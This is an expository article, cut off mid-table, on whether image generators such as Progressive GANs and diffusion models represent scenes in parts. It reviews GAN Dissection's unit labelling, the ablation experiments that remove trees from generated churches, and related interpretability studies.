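# Do image generators represent scenes in parts? Evidence from removing, adding and altering objects

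## What it means for an image generator to represent a scene in parts

An image generator is a neural network that turns random numbers, sometimes together with a text prompt, into an image. After training on a large collection of pictures, it produces new ones of the same general kind, such as churches, kitchens or faces, or whatever a prompt describes. A generated picture of a church usually includes a door, a roof and sky, and often a few trees. The network may not have separate internal variables for these things, even though a viewer sees them as separate, because ordinary training scores only the output and not how the network computes it. Researchers test for such variables by changing some of the numbers inside a trained generator (an intervention), letting the rest of the network run as usual, and measuring which objects in the picture change.

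### Generators, layers and units

Much of the early work used generative adversarial networks, or GANs. A GAN consists of two networks, as Karras, Aila and colleagues explain in *Progressive Growing of GANs for Improved Quality, Stability, and Variation* (2017). The generator computes an image from a list of random numbers, called the latent vector. The discriminator learns to distinguish generated images from the training photographs, and training uses its output to determine how to adjust the generator so that the next images are harder to distinguish. After training, the discriminator is no longer needed, and the generator maps a latent vector to an image in a single pass.

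Karras and colleagues built the Progressive GAN, the generator on which later researchers ran the first interventions described here. Its latent vector has 512 numbers. The first layer turns them into a 4×4 grid with 512 numbers at each position. Further layers recompute the numbers at each position from those at nearby positions in the previous layer. At intervals, the grid doubles in width and height until it reaches the size of the image. The last layer gives three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue.

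The values of one of the 512 numbers across all positions of a layer form a coarse map of the picture, called a feature map. The channel that produces this map is called a unit, and nobody specified what any unit should do. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) describes a version that produces images of 256×256 pixels and has 512 units on an 8×8 grid in layer4. Each position in that grid corresponds roughly to a block of 32×32 pixels, so a unit with high values in the lower left of its map has its most direct influence on the lower left of the picture.

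Diffusion models have since largely replaced GANs in text-to-image systems. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes a process that gradually turns training images into noise, and a network that learns to reverse it. Generation starts from pure noise and removes it over many steps, with coarse structure settling before fine detail. Many of these models work on a compressed version of the image, which a separate decoder turns into pixels. For an experimenter, the main practical difference from GANs is that the same layers run again at every denoising step, so an intervention has to specify a time as well as a layer and a place.

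### Composing, replaying, or fitting textures together

In *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) asked whether doors and trees in a GAN's output are pure pixel patterns, or whether the network contains internal variables that correspond to the objects people perceive. On the project page, they contrasted composing a scene from known objects with memorising an image and replaying one just like it. They concluded there that the networks have learned "some aspects of composition".

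The two versions of the question are not quite the same, because a generator can produce pictures that appear nowhere in its training set and still have no variable for a door. It might only match each patch to its neighbours, putting brick next to brick and cloud above roofline, so that a door appears wherever the textures happen to form one. Kamb and Ganguli (2025), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, show that small diffusion models can produce new images in roughly this way, as mosaics of local patches. Original output is therefore evidence against replay, but it doesn't establish whether the generator represents scenes in parts.

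Under the three possibilities, we would expect different results when an experimenter sets a few of the generator's internal numbers to zero. If the generator replays stored pictures, the whole picture will probably be damaged or shift towards another stored picture. If it fits textures together, a texture such as leafy green might disappear from hedges and ivy as well as from trees, while bare winter branches stay. If it composes scenes from objects, a modest set of numbers should control trees of any colour or shape across many pictures, and setting those numbers to zero should remove the trees but leave the church intact. These expectations are not strict deductions, since a memorised picture could itself be stored in the network in pieces, but they show why the experiments look at many images and several object classes.

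### Why the question is about encoding

Write $\mathbf{z}$ for the latent vector, $\mathbf{x}$ for the image and $G$ for the generator. Now cut the generator in two at some layer. The part before the cut, $h$, computes that layer's activations $\mathbf{r}$, and the part after it, $f$, turns them into the image:

$$\mathbf{r} = h(\mathbf{z}), \qquad \mathbf{x} = f(\mathbf{r}) = f(h(\mathbf{z})) = G(\mathbf{z}).$$

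If the image shows a tree, then $\mathbf{r}$ must contain that information, because one can always run $f$ on $\mathbf{r}$ and look at the picture. Bau and colleagues make this point at the outset. It holds at every layer, and for $\mathbf{z}$ too. It would hold even for a generator that stored an album of photographs and used $\mathbf{r}$ as a page number, since anyone with the album could look up the page and see whether it shows a tree. The presence of the information therefore cannot distinguish composition from replay, but the way $\mathbf{r}$ encodes it could.

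The argument needs amending for diffusion models, because one layer's activations at one step do not determine the final image. Later steps run the whole network again on the partly denoised image, and some samplers add fresh noise along the way. With such a sampler, there may be nothing in the model early in the process that determines whether the final image will contain a tree.

For the GAN, Bau and colleagues turn the question about encoding into a definite claim. Let $P$ be some of the positions in the layer and $U$ some of its units, with $\overline{U}$ for all the other units and $\mathbb{U}$ for the full set. The activations at those positions then split into two components:

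$$\mathbf{r}_{\mathbb{U},P} = (\mathbf{r}_{U,P},\ \mathbf{r}_{\overline{U},P}).$$

The layer represents an object class $c$ explicitly if, for some choice of $U$, whether the generator draws $c$ at $P$ depends mainly on $\mathbf{r}_{U,P}$ and hardly at all on $\mathbf{r}_{\overline{U},P}$. For example, if $U$ is 20 units in layer4, the number that Bau and colleagues typically use for one class, then 20 numbers at each position would mostly determine whether a tree appears there, and the other 492 would represent everything else.

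The claim is trivially true if $U$ contains all 512 units. It becomes interesting when $U$ is small and the same units work for every image the generator makes, and more so if doors and sky depend on largely different units. "Mainly" and "insensitive" are matters of degree, which the two basic interventions measure. Ablation sets the chosen units to zero and computes $f(\mathbf{0}, \mathbf{r}_{\text{rest}})$, where $\mathbf{r}_{\text{rest}}$ stands for all the activations that the experimenter leaves alone. Insertion sets them to a constant $\mathbf{k}$, high enough to represent the presence of the class, and computes $f(\mathbf{k}, \mathbf{r}_{\text{rest}})$. The experimenter can run both on the same latent vector, so any difference between the pictures comes from the intervention.

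The definition only covers parts encoded in individual units, but a network could encode "tree" as a weighted mixture of two hundred units. The network would then have a tree variable, but no small $U$ would satisfy the definition. Failing to find tree units is therefore weak evidence that the network represents only pixel patterns. Some later work searches for such mixtures directly.

### Four claims that need different evidence

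According to the composing hypothesis, the generator has what is usually called a compositional representation, an internal code in which parts of a scene have separate variables that one can change and recombine. The term combines at least four claims.

The weakest claim is that some variables control an object, so that changing them changes, for example, how much tree appears in the picture. That effect alone shows little, because zeroing half of a layer would also remove trees, along with everything else. Even this claim therefore needs a comparison with randomly chosen units.

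A stronger claim is that the control is selective, meaning that the same change leaves other classes largely unaffected. If a change removes the trees but not the buildings, the network does not represent the picture as one indivisible pattern. A variable that controls leafy texture rather than trees might also pass this test in a set of church photographs, where most of the leaves belong to trees.

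An even stronger claim is that parts can be recombined. To test this, an experimenter adds an object where there was none, or transfers one from another image, and the object must appear as the same kind of thing in its new surroundings. Removing an object doesn't establish this, because the variable involved might only strengthen or weaken the object within arrangements that the training photographs already contain.

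The most demanding claim is that the generator's output follows the relations between parts. *GAN Dissection* gives the example of a door that can appear on a building but not on a tree. This result is ambiguous by itself. A generator that only fits textures together would also keep doors out of the sky, since no training photograph shows a door's edge against cloud. Following relations therefore supports the claim that a generator represents scenes in parts only where there is already reason to believe it has control, selectivity and recombination.

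Relations between parts also conflict somewhat with the factoring definition. If a door appears only when there is a wall around it, then drawing the door depends on more than the door units. Parts can't be strictly independent and also have sensible relations, so the word "mainly" in the definition has to allow for some dependence on context, and how much is an empirical question.

### Degrees of "without labels"

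If people had trained a network by marking the tree pixels in each photograph, it would be no surprise to find a variable for trees in it. The finding is interesting to the extent that the network learned to divide scenes into parts without such help. Bau and colleagues (2020) call GAN training unsupervised, meaning that the network learns without human annotations. That description is accurate for objects but less accurate for the photographs.

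Their generators learned from *LSUN*, a collection of images that Yu, Seff and colleagues (2015) sorted by category. They first searched for images by pairing the name of each scene category with adjectives such as "messy" or "sunny". Paid workers then answered questions like "Is this a kitchen" for a sample of the results, and a label counted only if two workers confirmed it. A classifier trained on those answers accepted or rejected the images it was confident about and passed the rest to another round. The classifiers built on AlexNet and GoogLeNet, two networks that others had already trained to recognise images. The kitchen generator therefore received no labels, not even for where the stove was, but it learned from 2.21 million pictures that people and classifiers had sorted as kitchens. The GAN experiments are "without labels" in this fairly strong sense, although a separate generator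 learned each type of scene.

Class-conditional training gives the generator more outside information, because it receives a category label with each training image and takes one as input when it generates. Each ImageNet photograph centres on one main object, and the label names that object but doesn't specify where it is or what surrounds it. On CIFAR10, a set of small images in ten categories, Karras and colleagues report that the best earlier scores for image quality and variety were 7.90 without labels and 8.87 with them. They attribute most of the gap to "ghosts", malformed images that fall between categories. Their own generator scored 8.80 without labels, so labels were evidently not the only way to keep the categories apart.

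Recent training captions can describe a scene's objects and their relations in detail. Web captions are often poor, and *MONET* (2026), which describes a large open text-to-image dataset, notes that they sometimes miss the content of the image entirely. Developers now use vision-language models to write new ones. In *Lens*, the Microsoft Lens Team (2026) trained a generator on 800 million images with captions by GPT-4.1 that average about 109 words and cover objects, attributes, spatial relationships and background. In a smaller test on 130 million images, the team found that training on detailed captions alone gave better results than brief captions or an even mix of the two. The *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes general captions that cover the main objects and their spatial relations. For diagrams and other complicated images, it describes structured captions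 that explicitly list entities, attributes and relations.

In both systems, a frozen pretrained language or vision-language model also converts the text into the numbers the generator receives. An object variable inside such a generator is still worth finding, but the training text already divided scenes into objects, so we cannot attribute that division to the pictures alone.

The last kind of help involves no words at all. In *Representation Alignment for Generation* (2024), Yu, Kwak and colleagues add features from another pretrained network to the training of a diffusion transformer, a diffusion model that handles the image as a set of patches. The other network is typically DINOv2, which learned to describe images without human labels. During training, DINOv2 sees the clean image and gives a feature vector $\mathbf{y}_*^{[n]}$ for each patch $n$. The diffusion model sees the noisy version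 and has internal activations $\mathbf{h}_t^{[n]}$ for the same patch, which a small trainable network $h_\phi$ (unrelated to the $h$ above) translates into DINOv2's format. An extra term in the training objective rewards agreement over the $N$ patches:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{REPA}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\text{sim}\big(\mathbf{y}_*^{[n]},\, h_\phi(\mathbf{h}_t^{[n]})\big)\right], \qquad \mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{denoising}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{REPA}}.$$

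With this term, training on ImageNet took fewer than 400,000 steps to match a model that had trained for 7 million without it. The paper also examined the unaligned model. A simple classifier could read image categories from its activations reasonably well, best at layer 20 of 28, though much less well than from DINOv2's. So meaningful features do arise without alignment, at least in a model that receives class labels. But if someone finds object variables in an aligned model, they may come from denoising or from DINOv2, and only a comparison with an otherwise identical unaligned model could show which. According to *Pixel-Space Diffusion Transformers* (2026), alignment can also become a bottleneck late in training, when the model starts to learn visual variation that the pretrained network compresses or ignores.

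Even where the generator itself had no labels for objects, the experimenter's measurements do. To decide whether trees have disappeared from ten thousand images, Bau and colleagues run a segmentation model, a separate network that assigns an object class to each pixel and that learned to do so from human annotations. In *GAN Dissection* it distinguishes 336 object classes. It is far from perfect: in the 2020 paper its regions for objects reach a mean intersection over union of only 23.4% with the human ones, where intersection over union is the area two regions share divided by the area they cover together. (A mean over hundreds of classes includes many rare ones, and sky and buildings presumably do better.)

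The labels come from the segmentation model, not the generator. If zeroing 20 units removes the trees, it would do so even if no one had a word for trees. But the labels limit which parts an experimenter can find. Bau and colleagues found a unit in a living-room generator that consistently responded to the white letterbox bars at the top and bottom of some images. Their method couldn't label the unit confidently because the segmentation model has no class for such shapes.

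## Matching a generator's units to object classes

An experimenter who wants to remove the trees from a generated picture must first find which of a layer's 512 units are related to trees. Bau and colleagues do this with a procedure they call dissection, which compares each unit's feature map with the regions that objects occupy in the finished picture. Because dissection changes nothing inside the generator, a match shows that a unit has high values where trees appear, but not that those values cause the trees.

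### From a feature map to a score

Dissection began with image classifiers, where researchers could use photographs in which people had already outlined the objects. Nobody has outlined the objects in a picture that a generator has just produced, so a segmentation model does it instead. For one unit $u$ and one object class $c$, the procedure has five steps:

1. Generate pictures from random latent vectors and keep the unit's feature map for each one.
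2. Enlarge each map smoothly to the size of the picture.
3. Mark every pixel where the enlarged map exceeds a threshold.
4. Run the segmentation model on the picture and mark every pixel that it assigns to the class.
5. Compute the intersection over union (IoU) of the two marked regions.

In *GAN Dissection* the formula is

$$\text{IoU}_{u,c} = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{z}}\,\big|(\mathbf{r}_{u}^{\uparrow} > t_{u,c}) \wedge \mathbf{s}_c(\mathbf{x})\big|}{\mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{z}}\,\big|(\mathbf{r}_{u}^{\uparrow} > t_{u,c}) \vee \mathbf{s}_c(\mathbf{x})\big|},$$

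where $\mathbf{r}_{u}^{\uparrow}$ is the enlarged map, $t_{u,c}$ is the threshold and $\mathbf{s}_c(\mathbf{x})$ is the region that the segmentation model assigns to class $c$. The vertical bars count pixels, and $\mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{z}}$ averages over latent vectors.

In an invented picture of 1,000 pixels, the unit exceeds its threshold on 300 pixels, the segmentation model marks 400 as tree, and 200 are in both regions. Together the regions cover 300 + 400 − 200 = 500 pixels, so the IoU is 200/500 = 0.4. The formula averages the overlap and the combined area over all the pictures before dividing, so exceeding the threshold in pictures without trees lowers a tree unit's score. For example, if a second picture has no trees but the unit exceeds its threshold on 100 pixels, the total overlap is still 200 and the total combined area rises to 600, so the IoU falls to 0.33.

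The score depends on the threshold, and the two main papers choose it differently. In *GAN Dissection*, Bau and colleagues use a separate set of pictures to find, for each pair of unit and class, the threshold with the highest information quality ratio, $I/H$. Here $I$ is the mutual information, which measures how much we learn about whether a pixel is tree from knowing whether it lies in the unit's region. $H$ is the joint entropy, the total uncertainty about both. In the invented picture the ratio is about 0.05. If a higher threshold shrank the unit's region to 200 pixels, 180 of them tree, the ratio would rise to about 0.13. Bau and colleagues' rule would therefore select the higher threshold, giving an IoU of 180/420, or 0.43.

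In 2020, Bau and colleagues used one threshold per unit for every class, set so that 1 percent of the unit's values across all pictures and positions exceed it. This is simpler, but it limits the score for large classes. If a class covers 20 percent of all pixels, a region covering 1 percent has an IoU of at most 0.05, even when it lies entirely inside the class. Scores from the two papers are therefore not on the same scale.

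A unit takes the label of its best-scoring class if the score is high enough. The cut-off was an IoU of 0.05 in 2018, when the two regions also had to agree on more than 75 percent of pixels, and 0.04 in 2020. How strict these cut-offs are depends on the threshold rule. Under the top 1 percent rule, a unit with no relation to a class would score below 0.01, so 0.04 is well above chance. Under the 2018 rule, the unit's region can be much larger. An unrelated region and class that each cover 10 percent of the pixels would have an IoU of about 0.053 and agree on 82 percent of pixels, which just passes both tests. A label near the 2018 cut-off is therefore weak evidence, but an IoU of 0.3 is unlikely to occur by chance.

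### Object units in the middle layers

The best example in *GAN Dissection* is a unit in layer3 of a generator trained on dining rooms. Its region matches dining tables with an IoU of 0.34 over 1,000 pictures. The tables differ in colour, material, shape, viewpoint and clutter, and Bau and colleagues argue that the only obvious thing they have in common is that they are tables. This counts against the idea that the unit encodes a texture such as polished wood. It may not rule out the idea that the unit encodes position, since tables in photographs of dining rooms tend to stand in similar places. A sofa unit in layer4 of a living-room generator has an IoU of 0.29.

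The object classes that match a generator's units are typical of the scenes in its training photographs. Kitchen generators have units for stoves, cabinets and the legs of tall stools, and a conference-room generator has separate units for people's heads and bodies.

The number of units that match an object class varies by layer. In the living-room generator, almost no units in the first layer match one, apart from two with a bias towards the ceiling. Layers 4 to 7 have many units that match objects and their parts, and from layer 10 onwards most matches are with materials, edges and colours. The first layer may have so few matches partly because of the measurement, since a 4×4 grid enlarges into blobs that can't follow an object's outline. But coarseness can't be the whole explanation, because the sofa unit's grid is only 8×8.

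In a kitchen generator, Bau and colleagues found the most object and part classes in layer5. They list 19 units that match objects, 41 that match parts, one that matches a material and six that match colours. If these are all the matches above the cut-off, 445 of the layer's 512 units have no label. Part matches may outnumber object matches partly because the segmentation model could label 1,452 kinds of part but only 335 kinds of object. The parts include the top, bottom, left and right half of each object, so a unit that responds to most of an oven may well score best against one half of it.

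Bau and colleagues also applied dissection to layer4 of a bedroom generator at a series of checkpoints during training. The number of matching units, the number of classes they matched and their average IoU all rose. The researchers interpreted this as the model gradually learning the structure of a bedroom. But a Progressive GAN starts training at low resolution, and a segmentation model will recognise fewer objects in small, crude pictures, so some of the growth could come from better pictures making existing units easier to label.

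The same doubt applies to the comparison of three versions of the Progressive GAN. When the discriminator also received statistics on how much the images in a batch varied, the number of object, part and material types with matching units rose by more than 40 percent. A further change, normalising the activations at each position, raised the number of matching units by 19 percent. The pictures also became more realistic, which is hard to separate from the increase in matches.

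### Comparing the labels with people's descriptions

To check the labels, Bau and colleagues paid online workers to describe the 512 units in layer4 of the living-room generator. For each unit, workers saw the pictures in which it had its highest values, with the relevant patches highlighted, and described them in one or two words. Each unit received five to nine descriptions. For 201 units, at least half of the descriptions used the same word, such as "sofa", "fireplace" or "wicker".

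Dissection gave a confident label to 154 of those 201 units, and 104 of the labels matched the workers' own word. Most of the others were close, such as "ottoman" for "sofa" or "painting" for "picture". *GAN Dissection* calls these slight shifts in specificity, though "curtain" for "window" names a different object in the same place. A second group of workers rated the labels, and 149 of the 154 had majority approval.

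The five failures arose because people's labels and dissection's were based on different numbers of pictures. In one case, people saw mostly sofas in the 20 pictures with the highest values, while dissection found mostly ceilings across 1,000 pictures. Dissection may well be more accurate here, because the lower values also affect what the generator draws. People could name 47 units that dissection could not. Some of these, like the letterbox unit, encode things for which the segmentation model has no class.

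Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, give a more general reason to be careful with the workers' ratings. Their example is a unit that responds only to pets, tested on six images: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. Raters who see only the three pets can't tell whether the unit also responds to the bear, so "animal" fits as well as "pet". Over all six images, the IoU is 1 for "pet", 0.67 for "dog" and 0.5 for "animal".

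They then tested 18 ways of scoring labels by making the correct label too narrow or too broad and checking whether the score dropped. IoU was one of only five that passed. Judging labels from the highest activations alone failed. So IoU is a well-supported choice, but the 149 approvals show only that the labels fit the pictures raters saw, and a label that was much too general could have fitted them too. The rater check also doesn't measure how often dissection confidently labels a unit in which people see no consistent object, because it covers only the 201 units that people could name.

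### One class, many units

In the generators that Bau and colleagues dissected, an object class usually matches more than one unit. The dining-room generator has 31 units in layer3 that match tables or parts of tables, and the living-room generator has 65 sofa units in layer4.

Unit 314 of the kitchen generator matches parts of windows. Bau and colleagues tested how well it predicts large windows, using 800 generated images in which windows covered more than 5 percent of the area and 800 in which they did not. A rule that predicts a large window whenever the unit's highest value exceeds 8.03 was right 78.2 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. But the generator often drew large windows when unit 314's values were low. Bau and colleagues suggest that other units could draw windows too.

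The 65 units that match sofas might be interchangeable copies, might handle different parts or styles of sofa, or might each carry a small share of a mixture that only makes sense as a whole. IoU scores can't separate these possibilities, because each score describes a single unit. Removing the matched units in groups is more informative. The scores also don't show that single units match objects better than random mixtures of units would. Testing that requires a separate control.

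*Rosetta Neurons* (2023) finds similar sharing with a method that needs no segmentation model. It runs generated images through networks built for other purposes, such as classification, and looks for pairs of units, one in the generator and one in the other network, whose maps rise and fall together. A pair counts only if each unit is among the other's five most correlated matches across all positions in 1,600 images. The generators were BigGAN, StyleGAN2 and StyleGAN-XL, all newer than the Progressive GAN. A given set of models and images typically yielded about 50 shared concepts, and several units in the same generator often expressed the same concept.

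Because the method doesn't use a list of classes, it can also find things that dissection would miss or mislabel. For pictures of people holding a fish, the concepts include the head, hand, shirt and fish, but also contour, shading and skin tone. One unit seemed to encode hats, but when the researchers searched for varied latent vectors that reproduced its map, the resulting pictures showed that it encoded red. If most hats in a set of pictures were red, the unit's overlap score for "hat" could have been quite high. This is the main weakness of labelling units by overlap, and a better segmentation model would not remove it.

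### Errors in the segmentation model

The segmentation model's mistakes also affect every IoU score, and its mean IoU on objects is only 23.4 percent. *Unified Perceptual Parsing for Scene Understanding* (2018), which introduced the model, reports that the model assigned 77.1 percent of pixels to the right object class in the same test. A version trained and tested on one dataset with fewer classes reached a mean IoU of 41.2 percent, but its pixel accuracy rose only to 80.0 percent. The model is therefore probably much better than 23.4 percent suggests on the large, common classes that matter most for dissection, and worse on small or unusual objects.

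Random mistakes by the segmentation model mostly lower the scores, since even a perfect tree unit can't match a faulty outline of the trees. Systematic mistakes are more serious because they can create false matches. The segmentation model learned from real photographs, so its labels become unreliable when a generated picture looks unlike any of them. Bau and colleagues found units labeled "sky", "ground" and "building" in WGAN-GP, an earlier and weaker GAN trained on bedrooms. Its pictures were so distorted that the segmentation model had mistaken parts of bedrooms for outdoor scenes.

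To fix this, they discarded units that go with unrealistic pictures. They collected the images in which a unit had its highest values and measured how far these were from real photographs, using the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), a standard score that compares statistics of image features. Leaving out units with a distance of 55 or more removed the spurious outdoor classes. The right cut-off depends on the dataset, so someone still has to look at the pictures.

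### Object classes that the generator leaves out

When no unit matches an object class, this may be because the generator never draws that class, rather than because of how the network encodes images. To measure such omissions, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, ran the same segmentation model on 10,000 generated images and 10,000 training photographs and compared how many pixels each class covered.

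A Progressive GAN trained on images of churches drew too few people, cars and fences. The project page for *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate* also lists palm trees and signboards. The bedroom generator drew too few people, cushions, carpets and lamps, among other things, and the kitchen generator drew too few chairs and stove exhausts.

To summarise the gap in one number, Bau and colleagues define the Fréchet Segmentation Distance:

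$$\text{FSD} = \lVert \mu_g - \mu_t \rVert^2 + \text{Tr}\big(\Sigma_g + \Sigma_t - 2(\Sigma_g \Sigma_t)^{1/2}\big).$$

The vectors $\mu_g$ and $\mu_t$ hold the mean pixel count of each class in the generated and training images. The matrices $\Sigma_g$ and $\Sigma_t$ describe how much each count varies and how the counts vary together, for example whether images with more bed pixels also have more curtain pixels. On bedrooms, WGAN-GP scored 428.4, the Progressive GAN 85.2 and the newer StyleGAN 22.6. Two random samples of the real bedroom photographs differed by 5.57, so even StyleGAN's gap is well beyond sampling error.

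These counts can't distinguish people the generator leaves out from people it draws too badly for the segmentation model to recognise. Bau and colleagues therefore tried to make the generator reproduce real photographs containing people or fences. Searching for a suitable latent vector worked poorly, so they searched instead for activations $\mathbf{r}$ at an intermediate layer, from which the later part of the generator, $f$, produces an image. With a suitable $\mathbf{r}$, this later part can make any image that the whole generator can, so if $f$ can't reproduce a person, neither can the whole generator.

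The reconstructions left out the large people in front of the church entirely, rather than showing them smeared or malformed. They also left out the parallel lines of a fence. The search recovered images that the generator had made almost perfectly, so Bau and colleagues conclude that the omissions come from the generator and not from a failed search. I would put this slightly less strongly, because the search penalises activations far from those that the early layers normally produce and so doesn't try everything that $f$ could draw.

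The generator leaves whole objects out of otherwise intact scenes, as one would expect if it handles object classes separately. This isn't decisive, since a generator that only matched neighbouring textures might also fill the gap with more wall or grass. Rarity doesn't fully explain which classes go missing. People are more common than fountains in the church photographs, yet the generator tends to leave them out, and Bau and colleagues leave open why.

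Bohacek, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders*, made a similar comparison for four text-to-image diffusion models: Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, PixArt and Kandinsky. They compared 10,000 real images with images generated from their captions. Instead of a fixed list of object classes, they used 32,000 concepts learned by a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few items from a large learned list. The activations came from running DINOv2 on the finished images, so this study also tests the generators' output, not their internal variables.

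For each concept, they subtracted its average strength in the real images from that in the generated ones, then converted the difference to a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means no difference. In all four models, the concepts that were too weak outweighed those that were too strong. Bird feeders, DVD discs and the white space on documents were among the weak ones, while wood backgrounds and palm trees appeared too often. The gaps were similar in the two versions of Stable Diffusion (correlation 0.82), but those in Stable Diffusion 1.5 were much less similar to those in PixArt (0.41) and Kandinsky (0.46). Here, concepts that were uncommon in the real images did tend to have the largest gaps.

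## Removing trees, windows and chairs from generated scenes

A generator computes its units before the picture, so the trees in a picture can't cause a unit's high values. But a unit whose feature map matches the trees may still not draw them. An earlier layer might raise two units wherever a tree is about to appear, while the later layers use only one of them to draw it. The second unit might tint the sky between the branches, or change nothing visible, and its feature map would match the trees just as well. Bau and colleagues state on their project page that unit 365 in layer4 of a church generator draws trees and that unit 43 draws domes, which are claims that only an intervention can justify.

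### Ablation and the average causal effect

Let $\mathbf{x}_a$ be the picture that results from zeroing a set of units $U$, and $\mathbf{x}_i$ the picture that results from inserting them. In *GAN Dissection*, Bau and colleagues count $U$ as a cause of an object if the object appears in $\mathbf{x}_i$ and disappears from $\mathbf{x}_a$. They measure this with the average causal effect:

$$\delta_{U \to c} = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{z},P}[\mathbf{s}_c(\mathbf{x}_i)] - \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{z},P}[\mathbf{s}_c(\mathbf{x}_a)]}{\mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{z},P}[\mathbf{s}_c(\mathbf{x})]}.$$

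Each average is the share of pixels, across many latent vectors and positions, that the segmentation model assigns to class $c$. The denominator is this share in the unchanged pictures $\mathbf{x}$.

Suppose trees normally cover 10 percent of pixels, but cover 16 percent after insertion and 4 percent after ablation. The effect is (16 − 4)/10 = 1.2. Suppose doors normally cover 0.5 percent, but cover 0.8 percent after insertion and 0.2 percent after ablation. The raw difference is only 0.6 percentage points, compared with 12 for trees, but dividing by 0.5 gives 1.2 again. Without dividing by normal coverage, units for small or rare objects would always seem weak.

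However, this single score doesn't show how much of the effect comes from insertion and how much from ablation. The tree example combines a gain of 0.6 from insertion with a loss of 0.6 from ablation, but 22 percent after insertion and 10 percent after ablation would also give 1.2. In that case the units could add trees, but the trees already in the pictures wouldn't depend on them. The formula also counts only one class, so a set of units whose removal turned every picture grey would score as well on ablation as a set whose removal erased only the trees. For removals, it is therefore more useful to look at ablation by itself (a 60 percent loss of tree pixels in the first example) and to check separately what happened to everything else.

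### Searching for a set of units

Because several units usually share an object class, the experimenter has to find a good set, but there are more than $10^{35}$ ways to choose 20 units from 512. Bau and colleagues therefore give every unit a weight $\alpha_u$ between 0 and 1, which specifies how strongly to intervene on it, and adjust all 512 weights together. At the chosen positions, the partly ablated and partly inserted pictures are

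$$\mathbf{x}'_a = f\big((\mathbf{1}-\boldsymbol{\alpha}) \odot \mathbf{r}_{P},\ \mathbf{r}_{\text{rest}}\big), \qquad \mathbf{x}'_i = f\big(\boldsymbol{\alpha} \odot \mathbf{k} + (\mathbf{1}-\boldsymbol{\alpha}) \odot \mathbf{r}_{P},\ \mathbf{r}_{\text{rest}}\big),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies unit by unit, $\mathbf{k}$ holds the insertion values and $\mathbf{r}_{\text{rest}}$ is the activations at all other positions. If a unit has the value 4, an insertion value of 10 and a weight of 0.25, partial ablation lowers it to 3 and partial insertion raises it to 5.5. A weight of 1 gives full ablation or insertion, and a weight of 0 leaves the unit alone.

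Gradient descent then looks for the weights that minimise

$$-\delta_{\boldsymbol{\alpha} \to c} + \lambda \lVert \boldsymbol{\alpha} \rVert_2 .$$

The first term rewards a large causal effect. The second penalises large weights, because otherwise the search could intervene on the whole layer. Each unit's starting weight is its IoU for the class divided by the highest IoU of any unit, so the best match starts at 1.

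Most of a church picture is sky, grass or trees, where a door will not appear whatever the weights are. Bau and colleagues therefore draw half of the positions from places where the class is present, and half from places where it is absent but would appear if they set all the units to $\mathbf{k}$.

After the search, Bau and colleagues keep the 20 units with the largest weights. The penalty shrinks weights in proportion to their size, so a unit with a slight effect tends to keep a small weight instead of reaching zero, and the penalty doesn't determine how many units to keep. They fixed the number at 20 to compare classes and generators on equal terms, which matters for the chair results below.

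They compared this method with taking the units that have the highest IoU for trees, removing more and more units from a church generator in each case. They report a stronger effect for the units from the search, as expected, because the search optimises the effect and IoU measures only overlap. Bau and colleagues still ranked units by IoU in their 2020 paper, which contains the best-known result on trees. Ranking by IoU probably makes the removal less complete, but it lets the experiment test whether units that match trees also control them, because the units weren't chosen for what happens when they are set to zero.

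### Trees in front of churches

The 2020 experiment used layer4 of a Progressive GAN trained on photographs of churches. Bau and colleagues zeroed the 20 units with the highest IoU for trees, about 4 percent of the layer. Zeroing these same units in 10,000 random images reduced the number of tree pixels by 53.3 percent. Zeroing larger sets of units removed more tree pixels, and the pictures showed fewer and smaller trees.

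The units' match with trees therefore predicted their control over trees, but far from completely. This set of 20 only just meets the "mainly" in the definition of an explicit representation. In this generator, everything after layer4 depends on layer4 alone, so the tree pixels that remain must come from the other 492 units. Some of those may also be tree units, with lower IoU scores, and some may encode trees only as part of a mixture.

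Bau and colleagues report that the buildings stay unchanged and the pictures look about as realistic as before. They illustrate this with examples but don't give a count of building pixels to go with the 53.3 percent. Such a count would need careful interpretation, because it should rise when a tree no longer covers part of a church. A fairer measure would compare only the parts of the building visible in both pictures.

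### Artifact units as a control

An experiment that Bau and colleagues designed for another purpose makes it less likely that trees disappear simply because zeroing any 20 units damages the picture and fine, irregular detail is lost first. Some generated pictures contain artifacts, which are visibly defective patches. For each of the 512 units in layer4, the researchers looked at the ten images, out of 1,000, in which the unit had its highest values. They flagged 20 units whose images had noticeable artifacts and then zeroed them.

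Zeroing the 20 chosen units lowered the pictures' FID, a measure of their distance from real photographs, from 43.16 to 27.14. Zeroing 20 random units instead left it at 43.17. Human raters judged the repaired picture more realistic than the original in 72.4 percent of comparisons, against 49.9 percent for the random units. So the effect of zeroing 20 units in this layer depends on which units they are.

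This is good evidence that the method can be specific, but it is only an indirect control for the trees. Bau and colleagues computed the FID on 10,000 images chosen because the flagged units had high values in them. Removing the flagged units could therefore improve these images more than others, while removing random units may have had little effect because their values may have been low there. FID also summarises a whole collection of images and doesn't count objects. A direct control would be to count tree pixels after zeroing 20 random units, preferably ones with values as high as those of the tree units.

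Later work found random ablation more harmful than earlier work had. In *Automatic Correction of Internal Units in Generative Neural Networks*, Tousi, Jeong and colleagues (2021) hand-labelled 1,000 defective images from each of three Progressive GANs and compared several ways of repairing them.

| FID of the defective images (lower is better) | Churches | Faces | Bedrooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any change | 46.95 | 36.16 | 61.17 |
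| Random units | 53.43 | 42.10 | 67.46 |
| Units selected by the FID of their top images | 40.66 | 44.37 | 48.48 |
| Units selected by overlap with defective regions | 32.82 | 35.40 | 44.93 |

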